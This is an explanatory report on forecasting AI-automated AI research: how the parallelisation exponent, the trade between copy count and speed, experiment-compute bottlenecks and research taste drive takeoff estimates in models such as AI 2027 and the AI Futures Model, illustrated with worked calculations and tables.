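Some researchers believe they have reason to expect only limited gains from more labour. The interviewee who described experiments queuing for chips reported that this was already true at one company at least. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that anyone could be confident of this without varying the amount of labour and measuring the result.

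Another problem, according to a commenter on the post, is that researchers have adapted their methods to the present ratio of labour to computing power. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way to use them. It could not complete a normal training run for a large model, because that takes longer than a week. If the field had developed with slow researchers and abundant chips, training runs would finish in a day, and automated searches would do much of the work that now depends on human judgement.

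The commenter thinks a SlowCorp that had adapted to its constraints would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than the SlowCorp in the thought experiment. Part of SlowCorp's loss comes from the sudden disruption, and AutomatedCorp would not get a matching gain from a sudden change in the other direction. As an illustration, if a well-adapted SlowCorp made a quarter of NormalCorp's progress instead of a tenth, the argument from symmetry would support a speedup of about 4 for AutomatedCorp, before accounting for its larger increase in staff. The commenter could not picture the adapted company clearly enough to offer a number.

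Greenblatt and Lifland answer part of this in their post. They concede that a week is awkwardly short for people to work in, and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computing power. They also note that fifty years might be more than fifty times as useful as one, because workers would spend a smaller share of the time getting started. Their point about the ten-million-fold growth in computing power is weaker here because, as the commenter observes, that growth was gradual and the field adapted along the way.

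The alien example is a better reply, because the aliens would have adapted to their own slowness long ago. But it is less appealing than the original argument, because most people can imagine how badly a company would do if it suddenly had one week instead of a year, while hardly anyone has an intuition about how fast AI would progress in a civilisation whose researchers had always been slow.

Another commenter argues that the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of the largest models, not computing power in general. The number of such experiments did not grow ten-million-fold, because the largest models grew too. If so, past growth is weak evidence of what would happen if a company added labour without adding large experiments. The commenter doubts that researchers could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2. Forethought's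 interviewee had a similar doubt about training on people's ratings.

The authors reply, with low confidence, that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. It might train them with 1,000 times less compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the usual pace, so that it could run many experiments near the new target size. If the AIs made research twenty times faster, they could recover four years of progress in about ten weeks (this calculation is not in the discussion). The authors also argue that the strongest form of the objection would make all past algorithmic progress irrelevant to future models, although developers still use old inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The commenters don't dispute that old gains last, but one of them expects new gains to require ever larger experiments.

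One commenter argues that if the number of experiments is fixed, a faster researcher mainly gets more time to think between results. The commenter suspects that this extra thinking has sharply diminishing returns, and that researchers develop taste mostly by seeing how experiments turn out. If so, an AI that thinks fifty times faster than a person would develop taste little faster than its human colleagues, because it would see no more results than they do unless it made the experiments smaller or quicker.

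## Trading speed against the number of copies

Forecasts describe AI researchers who are both faster and more numerous than people, but a company with a fixed supply of chips can run more copies only by running each one more slowly. Whether it should run many slow copies or a few fast ones depends on how much efficiency a workforce loses by working in parallel. Modellers represent this loss with the parallelisation exponent, λ.

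### An exchange rate between copies and speed

If N workers each run at s times human speed, their combined labour, measured against one person at normal speed, is:

labour = s × N^λ

When λ is 1, nothing is lost by working in parallel, so doubling the number of workers is as good as doubling their speed. When λ is 0, workers after the first add nothing. When λ is 0.5, doubling the speed doubles the labour, but doubling the number of workers multiplies it by only 1.41.

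With λ at 0.5, thirty copies that each run at thirty times human speed are worth 30 × √30, or about 164. Nine hundred copies at human speed do the same total amount of thinking but are worth only √900, or 30. The table applies the formula to other values of λ.

| λ | 900 copies at normal speed | 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 1 copy at 900 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 59 | 900 |
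| 0.4 | 15 | 117 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 164 | 900 |
| 0.6 | 59 | 231 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 117 | 324 | 900 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The formula measures only labour. Research also needs compute for experiments, so 164 times as much labour would speed up research by much less than 164 times.

### Why crowds lose output

Some of the loss comes from duplicated work. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research in the age of AI, warns that parallel projects risk rediscovering the same innovations. As an invented example, suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers would cover about 95 ideas, a thousand about 632, and ten thousand nearly all 1,000. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of ideas covered by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6.

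Researchers can avoid much of this by talking to each other, but coordination takes time too. Thirty people can form 435 pairs, and 900 people can form more than 400,000. No company lets every pair talk, so information has to pass through managers, summaries and shared documents, and some of it gets lost.

The rest of the loss comes from steps that have to wait for other steps. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell whether human-level AI is one huge, well-funded project away, explains that money speeds up research most when several approaches can be tried at once. It adds that problems that inherently take a long time, such as training a robot in the physical world, limit the pace of the whole project.

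A similar limit applies to computation itself. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that problems involving reasoning, decision making and changing systems need more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They draw on complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require, in which researchers have long recognised that some problems are hard to split up. Their argument is about how a model computes an answer, not how a company organises its staff, but if a research project depends on a problem of this kind, adding copies won't finish it much sooner.

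A single exponent combines all these losses, although they don't grow in the same way. In the example of the 1,000 ideas, λ would be about 0.8 for the first tenfold increase in staff and 0.2 for the next. A value that fits a company of a few thousand people could therefore be too high for hundreds of thousands of copies.

### The values that modellers use

The AI Futures Model uses an exponent of 0.5 for coding labour, so multiplying the number of engineers by some factor is equivalent to multiplying their speed by its square root. The modellers' median estimate of coding uplift was that the AI systems available around the start of 2026 were as useful as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. Under this assumption, that is equivalent to making the existing engineers 1.34 times faster.

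Greenblatt's median for λ is about 0.55. He was responding to a suggested median of 0.4, which came with a warning that there is little evidence to determine the value. Greenblatt objected that if λ were 0.4 at every scale, 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI would be worth no more than one average researcher working 16 times faster, which he found very hard to believe. But it seemed reasonable to him that 1,000 researchers would be worth 100 working 2.5 times faster, which the same value implies. He concluded that 0.4 is plausible for changes near a company's present size, but not all the way down to a single researcher.

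Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy uses 0.7. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which models progress after AI has taken over AI research, uses 0.6.

| Model or person | λ | Speed at which 100 researchers match 1,000 | Speed at which 1 researcher matches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 |
| Forethought | 0.6 | 4.0 | 63 |
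| Greenblatt, median | 0.55 | 3.5 | 45 |
| AI Futures Model | 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Greenblatt, plausible near present size | 0.4 | 2.5 | Not meant to apply |

The last two columns, most of whose figures are not in the sources, show why the question is hard to settle by intuition. Values from 0.4 to 0.7 give results that differ by only a factor of two when 100 researchers replace 1,000.

Exponents also differ in what they measure. Forethought raises labour to a further power of 0.5, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives an exponent of 0.3 for the effect of the number of copies on the pace of progress, so doubling the copies makes progress 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. Two people who quote 0.3 and 0.6 may therefore agree completely. Greenblatt suspected this kind of mix-up in his own discussion, because he meant only the disadvantage of parallel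 labour, while the other figure may have included the shortage of computing power.

Davidson's 2023 model applies its crowding penalty, an exponent, to research effort as a whole. A commenter asked what would happen if AI took over coding and the same number of researchers each worked twice as fast. There should be no loss from crowding, since no researchers were added. But if the model treats the change as a doubling of research effort, an exponent of 0.7 reduces the gain from a factor of 2 to about 1.6.

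The same ambiguity affects Forethought's estimate of how much faster progress would be with thirty copies of each researcher, each working thirty times faster. One of its calculations applies λ only to the number of copies. The extra speed then multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and the extra copies multiply it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a total of 15. But Forethought's main equation applies λ to all research input, including speed, so 900 times as much labour would multiply the rate of progress by only 900^0.3, or 7.7 (the 7.7 is not Forethought's figure). The choice of equation matters about as much here as the value of λ.

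### The data behind the exponent

Economists call the loss from parallel research the "stepping on toes" effect. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis of published estimates, found an average exponent of about 0.2. Taken literally, that exponent means ten times the research resources would produce new knowledge only 1.6 times as fast. The meta-analysis may be the source of the 0.2 that sometimes comes up in discussions of AI forecasts.

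The average is a poor guide to λ for AI researchers, though. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias. The estimates also tend to be higher when economists measure research by the amount of labour, which is closest to what λ means here, and lower in samples that contain only rich countries. The studies also cover research in general rather than AI research.

Greenblatt believed the value of 0.4 came from studies of software engineering, but he didn't identify them. He described it as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, although the economic average is harsher. He also thought looking at how AI companies divide their work today would be more useful than building simple models of research as a network of dependent steps.

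Davidson gives two reasons why data on human researchers could make the penalty look too severe. The first is that salaries rise when spending on a field rises, so some of the money goes to paying the same people more. As an illustration (the numbers are not Davidson's), suppose that spending rises tenfold and salaries double, so the field has five times as many researchers. If the true λ is 0.6, output rises 2.6-fold, but comparing output with spending would give an exponent of 0.42.

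The other reason is that a growing field has to hire less able people, whereas the thousandth copy of an AI is as able as the first. Both effects suggest a higher λ for AI than for people, but the similarity of the copies is an argument for a lower one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't use an exponent in AI 2027's estimates, but their guesses imply one. Their gain of 7 from speed and their gain of 3 from numbers are both for a thirtyfold increase, so comparing the two cancels out the effect of limited computing power:

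λ = ln 3 ÷ ln 7 = 0.56

This calculation, which is not theirs, gives a result close to Greenblatt's median. But the result is based on brainstorming, and their interval of 1.5 to 6 for the effect of extra workers corresponds to a λ between 0.21 and 0.92.

Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment with the three companies suggests that λ falls as a workforce grows. They assign a factor of roughly three to both a fivefold cut and a fiftyfold increase in staff, which implies a λ of 0.68 below NormalCorp's 4,000 staff and 0.28 above it. One commenter expected duplication to cut AutomatedCorp's advantage from twentyfold to tenfold. Greenblatt replied that even with a λ of 0.4, fifty times as many workers are worth five times the speed. AutomatedCorp's workers would also be fifty times faster.

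### Why a heavy penalty favours fast copies

A low λ delays full automation by only a few years in Davidson's 2023 model. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a critique of the model, tested lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1. This delays full automation by five years under the model's best-guess settings, which otherwise put it in 2040, and by two years under aggressive settings, which otherwise put it in 2027.

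Davidson replied that the penalty for working in parallel has a different effect once AI can do the research. Instead of running a thousand copies of an AI, a company can run ten copies a hundred times faster. It can't make that trade with human researchers. The larger the penalty, the more the company gains by running fewer, faster copies. Davidson therefore believed that a large penalty would increase the boost to research when human-level AI arrives.

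A hypothetical company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AIs that do the thinking of a million people. The example assumes for now that the company can trade copies for speed without losing any output. The table shows how many times more labour the AIs supply than the human staff.

| How the company runs its AIs | Gain if λ is 0.4 | Gain if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million copies at human speed | 16 | 126 |
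| 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 166 | 407 |
| 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 copies at 10,000 times human speed | 3,981 | 1,995 |

Going from human speed to fifty times human speed multiplies the gain by 10 under the heavy penalty but by only 3 under the light one. Davidson is right that speed makes up for much of the loss, but the total gain is larger under the heavy penalty only in the last row, where the company has fewer AIs than it had people.

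That row is not achievable on the hardware in AI 2027, where Dean's fastest arrangement runs at about 100 times human speed. OpenBrain also has far more AI researchers in that scenario than it ever had human ones. For a workforce like that, a low λ still reduces the gain from automation, but by much less than if the copies ran at human speed.

### Where the hardware trade breaks even

Real chips don't exchange copies for speed without loss. Between Dean's two hardware extremes, each copy becomes 30 times faster but the number of copies falls 440-fold. The faster arrangement supplies more labour only if 30 is greater than 440^λ, which means:

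λ < ln 30 ÷ ln 440 = 0.56

This break-even point, which Dean's forecast does not include, falls inside the disputed range, just above Greenblatt's median and below the values Davidson and Forethought use.

| λ | Labour from the fast extreme, relative to the slow extreme |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 |

A company that believed λ was 0.5 would choose the fast extreme, and one that believed it was 0.6 would choose the slow one. Neither would lose much if it were wrong, because the two extremes are within about 40% of each other for values of λ between 0.5 and 0.6.

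The calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If chips for experiments are scarce, extra labour of any kind is worth less, so the differences in the table shrink. The break-even point could also move, because a thousand very fast copies might spend most of their time waiting for results, while 440,000 slow ones could at least monitor the experiments.

For most values of λ, the best choice lies between the two extremes. Going from the most copies to the fastest copies takes two changes. Spreading the model over ten chips doesn't reduce total output if communication is instant, so it is worthwhile whenever λ is below 1. Cutting the batch from 440 copies to 10 makes each copy only about 3 times faster and leaves 44 times fewer copies, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.29.

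A company would therefore do better to use several chips per model and keep the batches fairly large. For a given number of chips per model, the memory formula gives the batch size that supplies the most labour:

best batch = (size of the weights ÷ stored context per copy) × λ ÷ (1 − λ)

With Dean's 5 terabytes of weights and 25 gigabytes of context per copy, the best batch is 200 copies if λ is 0.5 and 300 if it is 0.6. On ten chips, a batch of 200 would run at 720 tokens per second. If λ is 0.5, it would supply 3.4 times as much labour as the slow extreme and 2.4 times as much as the fast one. Communication delays would reduce the advantage. Dean doesn't use an exponent, but the batch of 300 copies that fits the forecast for early 2027 is the best choice for a λ of 0.6.

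The same test applies to other ways of trading copies for speed, such as Steinhardt's rule and Anthropic's fast modes. Fast mode for Claude Opus 5 doubles the price per token, so a fixed budget buys half as many tokens, enough to run a fifth as many copies at 2.5 times the speed.

| Exchange | Gain in speed | Fall in number of copies | Pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's slow extreme to fast extreme | 30 | 440 | 0.56 |
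| Steinhardt's rule | 25 | 125 | 0.67 |
| Fast mode for Claude Opus 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, at its launch price | 2.5 | 15 | 0.34 |

Only the speeds and prices come from the sources. Prices can differ from what the hardware costs to run, so the last two rows describe a customer's choice, not an AI company's. Fast mode used to be a bad deal for that customer at most published values of λ, but now whether it is worth buying depends on which value is right.

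### A ceiling on useful parallel work

All these calculations assume that another copy always adds something. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use at any given time. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because it takes several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

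The exponent λ doesn't capture the limits on replacing speed with more workers. With a λ of 0.5, the formula implies that a large enough crowd could match a worker of any speed, so enough engineers could redesign a factory in ten minutes. Trammell proposes that a field's effective research input is the smaller of its raw input, such as the number of researchers, and the amount its "parallelization technology" can handle. This technology consists of the field's tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example.

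Trammell believes that parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of human researchers, so past data say little about the ceiling. Automation could make the number of researchers grow much faster than before. What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the ceiling makes no difference, and the standard models' predictions hold.
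- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing it to keep rising.

When AI software has improved faster than the research input behind it, forecasters often infer that automated research would keep accelerating. Trammell argues that this faster improvement is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient, because past data don't show how fast the ceiling can rise.

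Trammell gives two causes for the ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, because some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. A company can't avoid this by trying every possible model at the same time. Even if each weight had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion different models with 10 trillion weights.

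The other cause is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. AIs have some advantages here, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when AIs take over from people, but only once. After that, raising it is a research problem with the same limits as any other.

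Copies of one model also lack variety, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones.

Speed becomes more valuable if there is a ceiling on how many workers AI research can use at once. If λ is 0.7 and there is no ceiling, Dean's slow extreme supplies more than twice as much labour as the fast one. Now suppose the ceiling is 10,000 workers. On 1,000 chips, the slow extreme has 440,000 copies, of which 430,000 would be wasted, while the fast extreme has 1,000, all of which can be used. The fast extreme then supplies six times as much labour as the slow one. The ceiling of 10,000 is invented, and Trammell doesn't estimate the real one.

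Fast copies don't remove the ceiling, however, because they shorten the steps that consist of thinking but not the training runs. AI Futures changed its model in 2026 to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software. The change made takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed for unidentified serial bottlenecks by giving a 25% chance that takeoff can't be shorter than six months.

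It is less clear how much the ceiling matters in models where AIs also become smarter. Forethought's model converts every improvement in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies. Davidson, who worked on the model, concedes that assuming literal copies remain useful without limit would be extremely unrealistic. But Davidson expects much of the progress to come from smarter AIs, and one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of average ones could. Most of the model's "copies" would then represent greater ability, and the ceiling doesn't apply to ability in the same way.

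*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* criticises this conversion and calls the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than research taste. Trammell agrees that automation could speed up research by making each AI more capable, regardless of the value of extra copies. The ceiling is a stronger objection to forecasts that rely on huge numbers of AI researchers than to forecasts that rely on more capable ones.

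### Experiments that could measure the exponent

Companies already run large numbers of agents on single problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

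The result shows that a large group of agents can solve a very hard problem quickly, but it isn't enough to estimate λ, because there is no second run to compare it with. A thousand agents would have needed about 139 hours if λ is 0.2, 278 hours if it is 0.5, and about 700 if it is 0.9. The 88 hours are consistent with all three values, so most of the agents may have been essential or may have repeated each other's work. The problem also differs from AI research because a proof doesn't have to wait for a training run.

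Trammell, who wrote in July 2026 that the question had "barely been studied", proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Fixing the time matters because in a long project, the slowdown from using up the easy ideas would look like a loss from parallel work.

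The academic paper behind the article also suggests studying the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If each one works without the others, separate teams could have found them all at the same time. If an improvement works only on top of earlier ones, researchers probably had to find the earlier ones first.

An experiment that varied only the number of agents would leave λ uncertain, because the result would also depend on how much computing power the agents had for experiments. Running the same agents at different speeds would help. Suppose that, with the same chips for experiments in both cases, ten times as many agents make 1.5 times as much progress, and agents ten times as fast make 2.5 times as much. Then λ would be ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.5, or 0.44. But that value would come from a small model that trains quickly. On the largest models, where a single training run can take months,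 agents would spend far more of their time waiting, and the trade-off between speed and numbers could be quite different.

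## How much the forecasts change when the speed figure changes

A company that has found the best balance between copies and speed still needs to know how much progress the speed would bring. Making AI researchers ten times faster could speed up research tenfold or hardly at all, depending on the forecasting model and what it assumes about which parts of the work get faster and how well fast labour can make up for scarce computing power.

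### When only coding gets faster

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI speeds up only that half, then by Amdahl's law, coding 10 times faster makes research 1.82 times as fast. Coding 30 times faster makes it 1.94 times as fast, and coding 100 times faster makes it 1.98 times as fast. If a forecaster assumed coding would be 10 times faster and it turned out to be 100 times faster, research would be only 9% faster than forecast.

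Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code. In practice, researchers who can get code almost for free may find uses for more of it, such as extra checks or a larger set of small experiments. In a note on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses a formula that allows for this:

research speedup = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

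If code output rises eightfold and coding takes half of researchers' time, research becomes 2.83 (√8) times as fast, even if nothing else gets faster. METR chose one half because that was roughly the median of what the people it asked found reasonable, but it is very unsure of the value. Under the same formula, coding 10, 30 and 100 times faster would make research 3.2, 5.5 and 10 times as fast (these three results are not METR's), so a tenfold error in coding speed produces about a threefold error in research speed.

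The two formulas differ in the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. In Amdahl's law σ is 0, which means the inputs have to come in fixed proportions, and in METR's formula it is 1. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are complements, speeding up one of them without limit brings only a limited gain. With σ at 0.5, the same three coding speeds would make research 2.3, 2.9 and 3.3 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would make it only 4 times as fast.

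The choice of σ matters less if the calculation starts from how much code researchers produce. METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows two effects that nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers shift time away from coding, so coding must have become more than eight times faster to produce eight times as much code, but the extra code is also worth less. With σ at 0.5, coding would have to be about 23 times faster, and research would be 2.7 times as fast, close to the 2.83 for a σ of 1 (this example is not METR's). The effects cancel best near an eightfold increase in code. Forecasts of future AI can't rely on this cancellation, because nobody has yet seen how much code a superhuman coder would produce.

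### When all research labour gets faster

Superhuman AI researchers would also be faster at choosing experiments and interpreting results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the effect only for thirty times human speed, but their reasoning applies to any speed.

If k is the speed of the workers and s is the share of their usual pace that they would keep with a tenth of their computing power, the formula behind the forecast's gain of 7 becomes:

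gain = k × s^(log₁₀ k) = k^(1 + log₁₀ s)

| Pace kept with a tenth of the computing power (s) | 10 times faster | 30 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest answer in the poll) | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 40% (the forecast's assumption) | 4 | 7.7 | 16 |
| 60% (median answer) | 6 | 14 | 36 |
| 100% (highest answer) | 10 | 30 | 100 |

The forecast's own figure of 7 is for the 40% row at thirty times human speed. The other results are new calculations.

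Each tenfold increase in speed multiplies the gain by 10 × s. With s at the forecast's 40%, going from 10 to 100 times human speed makes research four times faster. At thirty times human speed, going from the lowest to the highest answer in the poll makes research eleven times faster. Uncertainty about computing power therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about speed.

Speed is the first of four steps in Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the superhuman AI researcher, which gives a progress multiplier of 25. If the other three steps stay the same, the multiplier would be about 15 with workers 10 times faster than people and about 59 with workers 100 times faster. Both results assume the same number of workers, so the company would need more chips to reach higher speeds.

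### From multipliers to dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland turn multipliers into dates by first estimating how long people would take to reach each milestone without AI help or more chips. Their median estimate for going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher is 19 years. At a constant multiplier of 25, that step would take 0.76 years. The published median is 0.3 years because the multiplier rises from 25 towards 250 during that period. Halving every multiplier would double the time.

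A simple formula comes close to the forecast's simulation. If the multiplier grows from m₁ to m₂ by a constant percentage for each unit of research completed, then:

time = human-only years × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

The formula reduces the 19 years to 0.30 years. The last stage, from a superintelligent AI researcher to an AI that far exceeds the best people at every cognitive task, would take people 95 years. With a multiplier rising from 250 to 2,000, the formula reduces this to 0.16 years. Both results match the published medians. For the first stage, from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, the formula gives 0.4 years instead of the published 0.3, partly because it leaves out the forecasters' 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.

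The formula, which is not in the forecast, makes it possible to see how the whole takeoff responds to each assumption:

| Change to the forecast | Months from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Workers 10 times faster than people instead of 30 | 17 |
| Workers 100 times faster | 6 |
| 20% of the usual pace with a tenth of the computing power, instead of 40% | 23 |
| 60% of the usual pace | 7 |
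| 100% of the usual pace | 4 |
| 60 human-only years in the middle stage instead of 19 | 18 |

All rows leave the superhuman coder's multiplier at 5, because that estimate already assumes that coding takes almost no time.

The last row shows the effect of a guess unrelated to speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI matches a company's median researcher after 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need another 5 years to get from there to the superhuman AI researcher. That raises the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. Because the next gap in skill is twice as large, they assume that the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, which leaves 19 years of work. If people needed another 10 years instead of 5, the total would first double to 20 and then quadruple to 80, which leaves 60 years of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland work through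 both cases, and their 80% interval for the 19-year figure runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

The top of that interval is 165 times the bottom, while the tenfold range of speeds in the table changes the length of takeoff by less than a factor of three. In this forecast, the difficulty of the remaining research adds much more uncertainty than the speed of the automated researchers.

### The objection from Amdahl's law

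Some critics describe AI 2027 as a bet against Amdahl's law. They object that the scenario's multipliers become so large that even tiny delays would prevent them. Under Amdahl's law, even if all other work is instant, a multiplier of 25 is possible only if at most 4% of the original research time stays at its old pace. The limit is 0.4% for a multiplier of 250 and 0.05% for 2,000. That last limit is one hour in a 2,000-hour working year, and a single training run that nobody can shorten would exceed it.

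Tasks that only people can do would have the same effect. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements and separates two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency gives more AI research work for each unit of computing power, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction matters for speed. Suppose that people still have to do 10% of the work and AI does the rest thirty times faster. By Amdahl's law, research goes 7.7 times as fast. Tripling the AI's speed raises this to 9.1, but halving the human share raises it to 12. (The numbers are invented, and the paper leaves out experiment compute.)

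Kokotajlo and Lifland again reply that fast AI researchers can redesign the work around a bottleneck. The AI researchers could make each experiment smaller and less wasteful, and could also choose research that needs few chips, such as building complicated scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps). The time spent on experiments would then shrink too.

A higher speed multiplier requires a larger cut in the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose this waiting takes half of the original research time and everything else becomes instant. To reach a multiplier of 25, the company would have to learn 12.5 times as much from each hour of experiments. It could do this by running experiments at a third of their former size and getting about four times as much useful information from each. It would have to learn 125 times as much per hour for a multiplier of 250,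 and 1,000 times as much for a multiplier of 2,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast relies on the view that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than top researchers at choosing experiments. They argue that returns don't seem to diminish sharply among the best people, and they see no reason to think people are close to the limits of intelligence. Better debugging and monitoring can't plausibly provide a thousandfold gain, and Kokotajlo and Lifland don't claim otherwise. They write that without better choice of experiments, progress would "hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

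The reply therefore works well for the first multipliers, which need only improvements that engineers can already describe. For the later ones, it depends on the AIs having research taste far beyond human ability. The objection is right that speed alone can't produce a multiplier of 2,000, but AI 2027 doesn't assume that it could.

### How the AI Futures Model combines coding and computing power

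The AI Futures Model builds the shortage of computing power into its equations and has no separate input for the speed of an AI worker. For each coding task that AI can do, the model multiplies the computing power assigned to the task by an efficiency figure, which rises as AI improves. Ten copies at normal speed therefore count the same as one copy running ten times as fast.

The model combines labour on different coding tasks with a σ of one third, so a large surplus on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. It then raises the total, L, to the parallelisation exponent, which is 0.5 by default, and combines the result with experiment compute, C:

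experiment throughput = (α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1. The default for ρ is −0.155, which gives σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) ≈ 0.87. Labour can replace computing power fairly well at first, but because σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on what coding labour can achieve. The exponent of 0.65 means doubling the chips has less effect than doubling their usefulness would.

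Two more equations turn throughput into progress:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

In the second equation, improvements get harder to find as software gets better, at a rate set by β. A permanent doubling of research effort doubles the growth rate at first, but the advantage wears off. In AI 2027's timelines model, the advantage implicitly lasted forever. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting this and lowering the estimated help from early AI coders made the forecast date for the superhuman coder about two years later. Including experiment compute added roughly another year.

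The ceiling on coding labour is one of the model's least certain settings. Unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a factor of 2 to 201 (90% interval), with a geometric midpoint of about 20. The table applies the throughput equation to the low, middle and high values. It treats speed as a direct increase in serial labour, which the model does not do. The AI Futures Project did not produce any of these results.

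| Change in coding labour | Gain if the ceiling is 2 | Gain if it is 20 | Gain if it is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times as many coders | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Coders 10 times as fast | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Coders 30 times as fast | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Coders 100 times as fast | 1.4 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 30 times as many coders, each 30 times as fast | 1.4 | 4.3 | 11 |

The model treats coders who are thirty times as fast the same as thirty times as many coders, so the first row applies to both. In the middle column, counting the thirty as speed raises the gain from 1.8 to 2.9. The choice of ceiling has a larger effect, with the gain from coders thirty times as fast ranging from 1.3 to 5.4.

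Research speed also approaches the ceiling very slowly as coding gets faster. With a ceiling of 20, coders who are 100 times as fast bring research less than a fifth of the way there, so a moderate error in coding speed has a fairly small effect on research speed. AI Futures estimates a coding uplift of 32 when the automated coder arrives in the full model's median case, while Kokotajlo uses 20 in a simpler version. By the same calculation, research would go 2.9 times as fast with an uplift of 32 and 2.6 times as fast with an uplift of 20.

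The middle column agrees well with AI 2027 on two points. Having thirty times as many coders, each working thirty times as fast, makes research 4.3 times as fast, compared with AI 2027's guess of 5 for the superhuman coder. Cutting experiment compute to a tenth slows research to 38% of its usual pace, compared with 40% in AI 2027.

Yet in the newer model, coders thirty times as fast give a gain of only 2.9, compared with 7.7 from AI 2027's reasoning about researchers who are thirty times as fast. This is partly because coders don't choose experiments, and partly because the newer model assumes extra chips help less. AI 2027's reasoning implies that a company with workers thirty times as fast and thirty times the chips would progress thirty times as fast. The newer model's equation gives about 14, presumably because more chips let a company run more experiments side by side without finishing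 each one sooner.

### Why research taste matters more than coding speed

In the AI Futures Model, research taste affects takeoff much more than extra coding speed does, because it multiplies the value of every experiment. The model initially assumed that researchers at the 99.9th percentile get 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as median researchers. AI taste starts within the human range and improves as AI systems get better. It eventually passes that of the best human researchers and keeps improving long after extra coding labour has stopped helping much.

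The time from the automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI research taste improves, which is the model's "automated research taste slope". Lifland raised his median for the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 after early results from a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. Halstead's median is about 2.7 and Kokotajlo's is 3. Several other settings can also stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years, including the gap between median and top researchers, the slowdown from a tenfold cut in experiment compute, and the ceiling on coding labour.

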